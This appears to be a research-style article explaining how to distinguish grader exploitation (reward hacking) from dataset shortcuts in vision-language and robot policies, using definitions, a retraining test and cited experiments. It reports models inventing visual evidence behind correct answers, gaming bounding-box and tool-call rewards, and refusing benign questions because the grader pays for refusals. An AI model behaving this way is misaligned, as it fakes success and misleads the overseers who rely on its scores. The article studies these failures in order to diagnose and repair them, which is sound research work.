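# Telling grader exploitation apart from dataset shortcuts in vision-language policies

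## Vision-language policies, graders and relevance maps

A vision-language policy is a machine-learning model that takes images or video together with text and produces an answer or an action. For example, it might answer a question about a chart, or steer a robot arm using a camera image and a written instruction. Developers train these models on large collections of examples and then often against a grader, which is a rule, a program or another model that scores each attempt. A trained policy can score well because it exploits the grader or because it relies on a dataset shortcut. Grader exploitation, or reward hacking, is learned behaviour that raises the grader's score without serving what the designers wanted. A dataset shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general.

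*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning that answers a question about a chart correctly and earns a high score, but makes up the visual evidence in its explanation. Someone who checked only the score or only the answer would have no reason to suspect that the evidence was made up.

Correct answers with bad explanations are common. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (2025) reports a manual check of an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, that found them on all six benchmarks examined, with the mathematics benchmark MathVision among the worst affected. *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2026) lists errors that can accompany a right answer about a chart: the explanation may misname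 the chart type, cite a value that is not there, pick the wrong evidence or get the arithmetic wrong. An investigator cannot tell from these errors alone where the fault came from, and also has to know how these models work and what their training rewards.

### From image and prompt to answer or action

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it represents as lists of numbers. A vision-language policy turns the image into tokens as well. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models that the Qwen team at Alibaba describes in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a vision encoder computes features for small patches of the image. A second, much smaller network compresses each two-by-two block of features into a single visual token of the size that the language model expects. After that the image gets little special treatment. In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of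 Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors go into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. (Qwen3-VL adds a second route, feeding features from three levels of the encoder straight into the first three layers of the language model.)

The response then comes out one token at a time. The probability of a whole response, as *MIRL* (2026) sets it out, is a product with one factor for each token. With $I$ for the image and $q$ for the question, a response of only three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, has the probability

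$$P(a, b, c \mid I, q) = P(a \mid I, q) \cdot P(b \mid I, q, a) \cdot P(c \mid I, q, a, b).$$

Each token depends on the image, the question and the text so far, but the formula allows the dependence on the image $I$ to be weak. If the question alone makes an answer likely, the model can give that answer, with a fluent explanation that describes a chart, while barely using the visual tokens. The model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, and the explanation need not reflect how the model reached that answer.

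Vision-language policies come in two main forms. Question-answering models output text. Robot policies, or vision-language-action models, map "multimodal observations and language instructions to actions" (*Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, 2026). They often replace the usual text output with a separate module called the action head. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) lists several designs for the action head, from a plain neural network to a diffusion model, which generates a movement by removing noise step by step.

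A robot's output also changes its next input. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a gripper that drifts slightly off an object, into a position that no training demonstration covers, where the policy may have no good action to take. A chart reader's mistake doesn't change the chart. But a robot policy that outputs only movements lacks the written explanation that a chart reader usually gives, which one can compare with the image.

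### Where data and grader enter training

According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), developers usually pretrain the vision encoder, connect it to an existing language model, tune the combined model on example instructions and answers, and finish with reinforcement learning. This process can be simplified to three stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning.

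In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from large mixtures of captioned images, documents, exercises, video and plain text. Qwen3-VL was pretrained on about 2.2 trillion tokens. In SFT, the model learns to imitate example answers, and Qwen3-VL used about 1.2 million of them. The Qwen team then added distillation, in which the model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. For the reasoning part of reinforcement learning, the team kept only about 30,000 queries. *LoopVL* (2026) reports an even larger imbalance, with 16.81 billion tokens for SFT and 6 million for reinforcement learning.

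These figures are weak evidence of which stage shapes behaviour most, because the model generates its own training responses during reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues used as few as 649 prompts in their main experiments, but with eight responses per prompt and five passes through the set, the grader scored roughly 26,000 responses.

Pretraining and SFT normally don't use a grader. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that its predicted tokens better match the tokens in the data. The model can learn any cue that helps with this prediction, including one the designers never noticed, and this is how it picks up dataset shortcuts. Reinforcement learning uses both data and a grader. The data supply the images, the questions and often a reference answer, and the grader supplies the score. So a policy that has been through all the stages may have learned a shortcut early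 and kept it, learned one late, learned to exploit the grader, or done more than one of these.

The stages are not completely separate, because a grader's blind spots can reach the policy through SFT data before reinforcement learning begins. The Qwen team, for example, used reward models, a kind of grader, to filter the example answers for SFT.

Most robot policies similarly learn first by imitating demonstrations, which people often record by steering the robot remotely, and then by reinforcement learning, if at all. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that not every task needs reinforcement learning. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) is a typical example of using both imitation and reinforcement learning. For each benchmark, its experiments start every task from the same SFT checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in training, and then train a separate policy per task by reinforcement learning.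 Keeping that checkpoint helps with diagnosis because researchers can directly compare behaviour before and after the grader was introduced.

### Reinforcement learning and the kinds of grader

Reinforcement learning here means: sample several responses, score them, and make the higher-scoring ones more likely. For one image and question the training program draws a group of $G$ responses from the current policy, and the grader gives each a reward $r^{(i)}$. In a widely used version, the program subtracts the group's average reward $\mu_G$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_G$:

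$$\hat{A}^{(i)} = \frac{r^{(i)} - \mu_G}{\sigma_G}.$$

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a further penalty usually keeps the policy from moving too far from where it started. Suppose two responses out of eight are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This is probably why the Qwen team removed queries that its preliminary model never got right and those with a pass rate above 90 per cent.

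The advantage applies to the response as a whole. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that a single reward at the end gives every step equal credit, whether or not it was correct. In the chart case, a right answer that scores above its group's average therefore reinforces the false description that came with it. This requires no plan by the policy to deceive anyone.

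What the policy learns thus depends on what the grader measures. There are several kinds:

- Written rules check surface properties such as format, length or the presence of keywords. They cost almost nothing to run. Yao and colleagues observe that cheap rewards of this sort tend to score what is easy to verify, which may not be what is correct.
- Answer checkers compare the final answer with a reference, and related programs run the model's code or test its output. They are precise about the result but usually ignore how the model got there.
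- Learned reward models predict which of two responses a person would prefer and boil the prediction down to one number. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that a policy can raise this number with an authoritative tone or tidy formatting, because people tended to approve of those.
- Model judges are other AI models that read a response and score it, sometimes with the image or a reference answer at hand. They cope with open-ended answers better than a rule does, and they bring their own biases and blind spots.

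The answer checker in Sinha and colleagues' chart system shows how little such a grader may cover. It puts text answers into a standard form and requires an exact match. It accepts a numerical answer $\hat{y}$ if

$$\frac{|\hat{y} - y^\star|}{|y^\star|} \le \tau,$$

where $y^\star$ is the reference and $\tau$ a tolerance. At 5 per cent, the tolerance that they use for evaluation, a reference answer of 40 admits anything from 38 to 42. Neither the image nor the explanation appears in the formula. Sinha and colleagues add other rewards for exactly this reason. Their model must also write out the data table behind the chart, and it earns credit for each correct heading and cell, so that an invented value now costs something.

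Robots also need graders, and the score has to come from the physical world. A person, a hand-written check or a learned success detector must judge each attempt, for instance by giving 1 for a stable grasp and 0 otherwise. Some systems use a vision-language model to estimate progress from camera images. *Physical AI* says developers must calibrate such rewards against physical outcomes. Calibration matters because a grader that works from camera images can mistake something that only looks like a grasp for a real one.

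### Relevance maps and the choice of repair

Attribution divides one output of a model among its inputs according to how much each contributed. When the inputs are the pixels or regions of an image, the scores form a relevance map, which researchers draw as a heatmap over the image. If a policy answers that March has the tallest bar in a chart, high scores on the bars and their labels would be consistent with the policy having read the chart, while high scores on a logo in the corner would suggest that it relied on something else. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is one way to compute these maps, and spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups large numbers of them to find the distinct strategies a model uses.

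A map of this kind can indicate what the output depended on, but it can't by itself show how training produced that dependence, and the same symptom can have different causes. In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) redrew charts with new data, kept the questions, and worked out the new answers. One chart showed the ages at which people take up and drop various activities. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly named watching TV as the longest-lasting activity in the category "Time Wasters". On a redrawn version with a different right answer, it named watching TV again, and its explanation fitted the old chart better than the new one. This closely resembles the case from Yao and colleagues, in which a model confidently described evidence that was not in the picture. But Jiang and colleagues suspect that the model may have memorised the chart or the question from its training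 data, and they add that their tests cannot rule out misreading.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner example in *Mirage*. They fine-tuned a small text-only language model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. Because the model could not see the X-rays, its success must come from flaws in the data, namely patterns in the questions and in how the benchmark was put together.

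The practical reason to care about the difference is that it decides the repair. A flawed grader calls for a new grader, and a flawed dataset for new data. If an answer checker pays for correct answers whatever the explanation contains, fresh charts will not change that. If the wording of a question gives the answer away, a stricter answer checker will not help either, because the answers that exploit the wording are correct and pass. (A grader that also checks the evidence might catch some of them, but the giveaway stays in the data.)

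To remove a dataset shortcut, the Qwen team discarded every math problem with an image that a text-only model could solve without the picture. The team also trained models to call image tools while reasoning, with rewards for correct answers and coherent reasoning. In early experiments, the models learned to make a single tool call regardless of the task, which was enough to earn both rewards. The team responded by changing the grader, adding a reward that compares the number of tool calls with an estimate of how many the task needs. Either change alone would probably have left the other problem in place.

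Yao and colleagues measured reward hacking in a task where the model must decide whether to answer or refuse a question about an image. A stronger model served as the oracle, an evaluator that stands in for the designers' intent, and judged which responses were reward hacking. With a grader that scored little beyond the choice to answer or refuse, the smallest policy hacked in 42.6 per cent of its responses. A grader that also compared the response with a reference answer reduced the rate to 25.5 per cent on the same training prompts. Keeping the less thorough grader and adding ambiguous examples raised the rate from 42.6 to 48.1 per cent. Part of that increase may come from harder test questions rather than the training, because the ambiguous condition had its own test set, which included borderline cases.

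## What makes a failure grader exploitation or a dataset shortcut

Deciding whether a response is reward hacking requires comparing the score it received with the score it deserved. Let $x$ be an input from the training distribution $D$, such as a chart with a question about it, and let $y$ be the response of a policy $\pi$. The grader gives this response a score $r(x,y)$. Let $o(x,y)$ be its score under the intended objective, which is the score the designers would give if they could check everything they care about. Yao and colleagues use the same pair of scores, with their oracle's verdict in place of $o$. For simplicity, suppose that both scores are either 0 or 1.

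In grader exploitation, $r$ exceeds $o$ on $D$ itself. One can measure this as the share of responses that the grader accepts and the designers would reject:

$$E_D(\pi) = P_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi}\left[\,r(x,y) = 1 \text{ and } o(x,y) = 0\,\right].$$

Every imperfect grader accepts a few bad responses by accident, so a positive share alone does not show exploitation. The policy has learned to exploit the grader if training against $r$ increased the share.

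A dataset shortcut does not show up on $D$. Detecting it requires another distribution $D'$, in which the cue no longer predicts the answer but the task is otherwise the same. In a pure dataset shortcut, $r$ and $o$ agree on $D$ and are both high, but $o$ falls on $D'$ because the policy keeps following the cue.

Suppose a model must name the tallest of five bars, and the tallest bar is red in every training chart. A policy that always names the red bar gets every training chart right, but only about 20 per cent right if someone recolours the charts at random. An answer checker with correct references marks the other 80 per cent wrong, so $r$ falls together with $o$. A second policy reads the bars correctly but invents the evidence in its explanation, because the grader checks only the answer. If the designers want honest evidence, $r$ is already 1 and $o$ is already 0 on the training charts,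 and recolouring them changes neither value.

Running the training grader on $D'$ can expose a dataset shortcut, but detecting exploitation of that grader requires a person, an oracle or at least a better grader.

Ordinary held-out tests miss dataset shortcuts because the test data comes from the same distribution as the training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with this arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the positions changed, because it was classifying by position and ignoring shape. Position and shape both give the right answer on the training distribution, so testing on that distribution can't distinguish them.

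For robots, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, use training data in which instruction A always comes with camera viewpoint A, and instruction B with viewpoint B. They build $D'$ by swapping the viewpoints, then count how often the robot attempts the task paired with that viewpoint in training. This count is more informative than a drop in success, which could have other causes.

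### Earlier definitions of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the total score that a policy can expect from the grader and $J_o(\pi)$ for the total it can expect under the intended objective. The two scores are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_r(\pi) < J_r(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_o(\pi) > J_o(\pi').$$

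In their example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the grader counts only the attic, it scores a robot that cleans just the attic above one that cleans the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the second robot. If the grader counts the attic and the bedroom, it never scores one fixed cleaning plan above another that the owner would prefer.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, if policies can randomise freely, two scores can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Nearly every useful grader is therefore hackable, so we can't use the definition of hackability to determine whether a particular trained policy has exploited its grader.

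*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking for a particular policy by comparing it with a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. The definition requires $r$ and $o$ to correlate over the base policy's behaviour. Average vehicle speed, for example, is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising $r$ produces a policy with a lower $J_o$ than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes graders that were never sensible, such as one that rewards the opposite of what the designers want.

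Comparing averages can hide hacking in individual responses. When Yao and colleagues trained their smallest policy with the grader that also checked a reference answer, the oracle's quality score rose 0.21 points above the SFT model's on a ten-point scale. By Laidlaw and colleagues' standard, this is not reward hacking, yet the policy was still hacking in about a quarter of its responses. An average is useful for deciding whether training helped overall, but finding and fixing one bad behaviour requires knowing the share of responses that show it.

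### The retraining test

An experiment based on these definitions would retrain the policy from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning, changing one thing at a time, to see which change removes the behaviour. One run would replace the grader with one closer to $o$ and keep the data. Another would keep the grader and rebalance the data so that the cue stops predicting the answer.

This should work because the grader affects the policy only through its scores. If $r$ and $o$ agree on every response that the policy samples during training, replacing $r$ with $o$ changes no advantages, and the policy learns the same thing, apart from chance. So even a perfect grader can't remove a pure dataset shortcut. If the policy was exploiting the grader, $o$ gives 0 to responses that earned 1 under $r$. When another response in the group earns 1, these responses score below the group average, and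 training makes them less likely.

That condition is the reason to start from the earlier checkpoint. If a policy already exploits the old grader every time, all eight of its responses will earn 0 from the new one. The advantages are then all zero, so the behaviour stays, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the old grader didn't cause it.

| Failure | Scores on $D$ | Scores on $D'$ | New grader, same data | Same grader, rebalanced data |
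|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $r$ and $o$ high | $r$ and $o$ high | Nothing to remove | Nothing to remove |
| Grader exploitation only | $r$ high, $o$ low | $r$ high, $o$ low | Removes it | Leaves it |
| Dataset shortcut only | $r$ and $o$ high | $r$ and $o$ low | Leaves it | Removes it |
| Both, as separate behaviours | $r$ high, $o$ low | $r$ and $o$ low | Removes the exploitation | Removes the shortcut |

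A policy with both failures might name the red bar and also invent its evidence. Because $o$ is already low on the training charts, a fall in $o$ can't show that the policy relies on the colour cue. The tester has to check the answers separately from the explanations.

The two flaws can also combine to produce a single behaviour. Suppose the designers want the policy to read the chart, but the question reveals the answer and the grader checks only the answer. The policy skips the chart because it can answer without it and the grader does not penalise this. Using a grader that detects the skipping may be enough to stop it, as may rewriting the questions so that they no longer reveal the answer. But if each flaw can sustain the behaviour without the other, the tester has to make both changes.

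Several experiments come close to one half of this test. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. This is a clear dataset shortcut, because placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour with the reward unchanged.

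Their maze experiment shows how the test could mislead. An agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner kept relying on location when the cheese appeared anywhere in a small region around that corner, and stopped only when the region was quite large. A tester who rebalanced the data too little would see the behaviour persist and might mistakenly attribute it to the grader.

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) compares two groups of vision-language policies, one trained on images alone and the other on images with captions from which it could read the answer. The captioned group earned nearly full reward for accuracy during training. On a later test with images alone, though, its score had risen by only 0.120, against 0.323 for the group trained without captions. Both groups had the same grader and training budget, so the difference must come from the data.

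Evidence from changing the grader is more mixed. Adding the comparison with a reference answer to the grader lowered the hacking rate of Yao and colleagues' largest policy (32 billion parameters) from 18.3 to 11.9 per cent, so the original grader was part of the cause. The remaining 11.9 per cent is hard to interpret because the improved grader matched keywords and still didn't check the visual evidence.

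*Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) describes a shortcut in which models that take both audio and images let the image influence their answers to questions about the audio. Six reinforcement-learning designs with different graders, including some that rewarded a good description of the sound or picture, all failed to remove the shortcut, and several strengthened the image's influence. This suggests that the grader is not the cause, but all six graders may share a flaw, and only a run with rebalanced data could confirm a dataset shortcut. Such comparisons should also keep the reward strength fixed, because *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) links it to the formation and reversal of visual shortcuts.

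### Goal misgeneralization

The CoinRun agent is also the best-known case of goal misgeneralization, in which a policy stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues define it by comparing two explanations of the policy's trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of situations and actions. The trajectory has probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ if it came from an agent pursuing some reward, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ if it came from an unoptimised program. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the test reward is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. *CoinRun* (2023) defines it more compactly: the agent maximises some other reward $R'$ everywhere, and this looks the same as maximising the intended reward $R$ only in the training environments.

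Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, drop the restriction to reinforcement learning and add the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform well. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and incurred repeated penalties. The training reward had been correct throughout, and Shah and colleagues explicitly contrast such cases with those where the designers specified the wrong reward.

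Goal misgeneralization of this kind is a dataset shortcut in which the policy remains competent and its behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of some goal. A network that recognises pneumonia by a hospital's metal marker on the X-ray relies on a dataset shortcut, but it is hard to describe it as pursuing a goal. Shah and colleagues' definition also covers behaviour learned from a prompt rather than from training data. They gave the language model Gopher a prompt containing ten worked examples, each an arithmetic expression with two unknowns. Given the expression 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model output the question "What's 6?" before answering.

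The definitions leave some room for judgement. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues never formally define how low the test reward has to be. The definition of a dataset shortcut has the same gap, because someone has to decide how far $o$ must fall on $D'$ before the drop counts.

### Inherited weaknesses and plain inability

A policy may have had a weakness before the grader or the latest dataset played any part. The simplest check is to run the earlier checkpoint on the same inputs. Yao and colleagues go a step further with a measure called the newly rewarded failure rate. It counts hacking only among inputs on which the grader scores the policy's new response higher than the response of the SFT model:

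$$\text{NRFR} = P\left[\text{hacking} \mid r(y_{\text{RL}}) > r(y_{\text{SFT}})\right].$$

In several of their settings, this rate exceeds the hacking rate over all inputs, so hacking is concentrated where the reward went up. They conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures. The result is good evidence that the grader rewards these failures, but the formula doesn't account for whether the SFT response was hacking too. If the SFT response contained a little invented evidence, and the new one contains more and gets a higher reward, the case counts as newly rewarded even though the model was already inventing evidence before reinforcement learning. Isolating new failures would also require that the oracle accepted the SFT response.

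Behaviour can also change during reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to what the grader measures. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an example from text-only mathematics. Random rewards raised the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that Qwen had seen the benchmark in pretraining. When given 60 per cent of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the problems, against 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. Researchers still dispute the cause, but random rewards carry no information about correctness, so much of the improvement must depend on something already in the model or on the training algorithm. A run with random rewards would therefore be a useful control in the retraining test. If a suspect behaviour also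 grows in that run, the grader's particular flaw probably isn't the cause.

Pretraining matters for dataset shortcuts too. Gerigk and colleagues trained several robot policies on the same demonstrations, and the policies differed widely in how often they followed the viewpoint. SmolVLA, a small policy, never did. When the researchers replaced its underlying vision-language model with others, the results generally got worse, even with one that scores higher on standard benchmarks. So a dataset can contain a shortcut that not every policy uses, and a tester who changes both the base model and the data won't know which change mattered.

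Plain inability is easier to recognise. If a policy does badly on $D$ according to both scores, it has no misleading success to explain. If it does badly only on $D'$, we need to check whether its mistakes follow the cue. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. It wasn't pursuing anything, so this was a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues likewise counted agents that died or got stuck separately from agents that missed the coin but reached the end of the level.

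The distinction affects how to respond to a failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a biased model of the reward. Improving the model of the environment would reduce mistakes caused by incompetence, but it could make the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

### What is lost when the terms merge

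Many researchers use these terms more loosely. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, write that reward hacking is "also known as goal misgeneralization" or shortcut learning in traditional reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking, and count it as reward hacking when a model skips the image and guesses from language. Geirhos and colleagues instead treat reward hacking as one form of shortcut learning, giving the example of a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing.

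There is a case for using one broad term for all these failures, because in each of them training produces a solution that is easier than the intended one and scores just as well on the measure in use. A theory of why this happens may not need to separate them.

Whether a failure is grader exploitation or a dataset shortcut depends on its cause, which also determines the repair. The Tetris program exploited its grader, scoring well while playing badly in the game it trained on, so someone had to change the reward. CoinRun's failure was a dataset shortcut. The reward was right, and the fix was to move some coins. Using one name for both hides which repair a policy needs. Yao and colleagues also call the exploits in their experiments shortcuts, so a reader has to check what the training rewarded before comparing their rates with anyone else's.

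### Graders that learned shortcuts

Yang and colleagues have more justification than most for merging the terms, because they study learned reward models. These graders are trained on data, so they can learn dataset shortcuts themselves. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) traced the problem from the grader to the policy in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used the known true reward for simulated robots to generate 52,326 comparisons between pairs of attempts. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

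| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Task success, learned reward | Task success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most of the training attempts brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a low signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions instead of a short distance between them. The signed difference keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot received more reward for moving the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The learned reward rated this policy well above the policy trained on the true reward (277 against 124), so the failure came from the learned reward rather than from poor optimisation.

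This is a dataset shortcut for the reward model, which learned it from the comparisons, but it is grader exploitation for the policy, because $r$ exceeds $o$ on the tasks that the policy trains on. Tien and colleagues similarly distinguish their experiments from goal misgeneralization, where the true reward is present throughout training, because in their experiments it is not. For the policy, $D$ should mean its training tasks together with whatever responses it gives to them, since $r$ and $o$ mostly agreed on the attempts in the comparison data, as the high accuracies show, and diverged on the attempts that the policy produced while optimising $r$.

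The retraining test leads to the same conclusion. Training the policy on more feeding tasks would not help as long as the old reward model scores them. Training a new reward model on different comparisons or inputs would help. In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues removed features irrelevant to the true reward, such as joint angles, from the reward model's input, and the policy's performance improved drastically. When the grader is a learned model, "fix the data" is ambiguous because it could refer to the policy's training data or the reward model's.

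Vision-language graders have the same weakness. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained each reward model on one of three collections of image-based preferences and tested it on all three. Average accuracy was 91.4 per cent on held-out data from the training collection and 68.1 per cent on the other two collections. Removing the images at test time lowered accuracy on the held-out data by only 2.8 points, so the models could do most of their grading from text alone.

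To test whether text shortcuts caused the losses elsewhere, Li and colleagues trained a text-only version of each reward model on the same data. They then split each unfamiliar test set into the comparisons that the text-only model got right and those it got wrong. The full model's accuracy was on average 39.5 points lower on the comparisons that the text-only model got wrong. Some of that gap may reflect comparisons that are hard for any model, but its size suggests that the full model relied heavily on the same text patterns.

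The POVID collection shows where such patterns come from. Its makers produced the bad answers by inserting false details into good ones. This often added descriptions unrelated to the question, so a reward model could learn to mark down irrelevant description without looking at the image. The model trained on POVID scored 100 per cent on that collection but as low as 47.8 per cent, below chance, on others. Li and colleagues then addressed this through the grader's training data, giving more weight to comparisons that the text-only twin got wrong, and average accuracy on unfamiliar collections rose from 68.1 to 78.5 per cent.

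A policy trained against such a grader could presumably earn reward through text patterns regardless of the image. Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to whether this will happen. Yang and colleagues compared a standard reward model for mathematics with one called InfoRM, and the two were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons (67.9 and 66.1 per cent). But the policy trained with the standard model solved 67.8 per cent of the test problems, while the policy trained with InfoRM solved only 48.0 per cent, down from 66.9 per cent before training. An investigator who suspects a learned grader may therefore need relevance maps of both the grader and the policy.

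### Right answers without looking

The hardest case for the definitions is a policy that answers correctly without using the image. Such answers seem to be within easy reach of current models. Asadi and colleagues divided the accuracy of leading models without images by their accuracy with images. For every model and benchmark they tested, the accuracy without images was greater than the amount that the images added, so this ratio was always above one half. (Lucky guesses account for part of it. With four options per question, a model that scores 45 per cent with images and guesses blindly without them would have a ratio of 0.56.)

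Reinforcement learning with an answer checker can produce the same pattern. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) reports that this training raised a model's average accuracy on a set of benchmarks from 43.0 to 62.0 per cent. The trained policy still scored 58.3 per cent with the images removed, well above the untrained model's score with them.

Whether this is grader exploitation depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted a correct answer, $r$ and $o$ agree and the policy has exploited nothing. It may still rely on a dataset shortcut, in which case its accuracy would fall on questions whose wording no longer helps. If they wanted a correct answer that comes from the image, the answer checker accepts responses they would reject, and the same policy is exploiting it. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) argues for the stricter objective on the grounds that correctness is not a sufficient proxy for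 reliance on visual evidence. The distinction may not matter for a quiz, but the stricter objective seems right for a system that will read new X-rays, since a patient's scan matters most when it differs from what the question would suggest.

The stricter objective is also harder to measure. High accuracy on blank images doesn't show that a policy ignores the image when it has one. High accuracy with only part of the image removed is even weaker evidence. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), deleting 75 per cent of the image tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3 per cent on a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, but the remaining quarter may often have been enough to see the object. Jiang and colleagues used a more direct method on charts, changing the image so that the right answer changed too.

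But that is also the test for a dataset shortcut. A policy that fails it relies on a dataset shortcut under either objective, and under the stricter one it also exploits its grader. Fixing the data is an acceptable repair under both objectives, but switching to a grader that rewards answers for following the image is a repair only under the stricter one.

A failure can be grader exploitation only if a grader took part in the training, however strictly we state the objective. The text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on X-ray questions learned from examples alone, so its success is a dataset shortcut.

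Whether a behaviour counts as a dataset shortcut can likewise depend on the stated objective. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem. The agent had learned colour as a shortcut if the designers meant "find the line", but it did what they wanted if they meant "find the yellow thing". The training reward fits both readings, so the designers must specify which they meant before anyone can call the agent's choice a failure.

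## Both failures in trained vision-language policies

Grader exploitation is easiest to recognise when a high-scoring response is plainly wrong on the training task itself. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking gives an example from visual grounding, where a model must draw a box around a named object. Some models learned to draw boxes as small as one pixel or as large as the whole image, which raised their hit rate without locating the object. Developers responded by changing the grader, for instance by penalising box size or requiring closer overlap with the object as training went on.

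In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe two other patterns in models that handle images. Models may guess from the wording of the question and ignore the image, or they may reach the right answer through contradictory or invented steps. Wang and colleagues attribute these patterns to graders that check only the final answer and to an imbalance between text and images that lets a model learn shortcuts from text alone. Since either cause could lead a model to guess, it takes an experiment to tell which one is responsible in a particular case.

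### Grader exploitation in questions about images

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, to answer benign questions about images and refuse risky ones. At each size, training started from an SFT model and used one of three graders:

- R1 knows whether the question is risky and checks whether the response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot". It sees neither the image nor a reference answer.
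- R2 also measures how many words of a reference answer appear in the response.
- R3 adds a check on visual evidence. It gives credit for words from a prepared list of things in the image (19 entries on average) and deducts points for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer.

The oracle was a much larger Qwen3-VL model, which saw the image, the risk label and the reference answer. It classed these shares of the responses as hacking:

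| Grader | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| R2 | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| R3 | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

R1's formula shows what there was to exploit. A refusal earns 3 points on a risky question and −1.5 on a benign one, while an answer earns −3 and 1.5. If the policy can only tell that a question is risky with probability $p$, refusing has the higher expected score when

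$$3p - 1.5(1-p) > -3p + 1.5(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

A policy that is unsure whether a question is harmful scores best by refusing many questions that are probably benign. When the training data include ambiguous questions, R1 gives 2 points for refusing them and 0.5 for answering.

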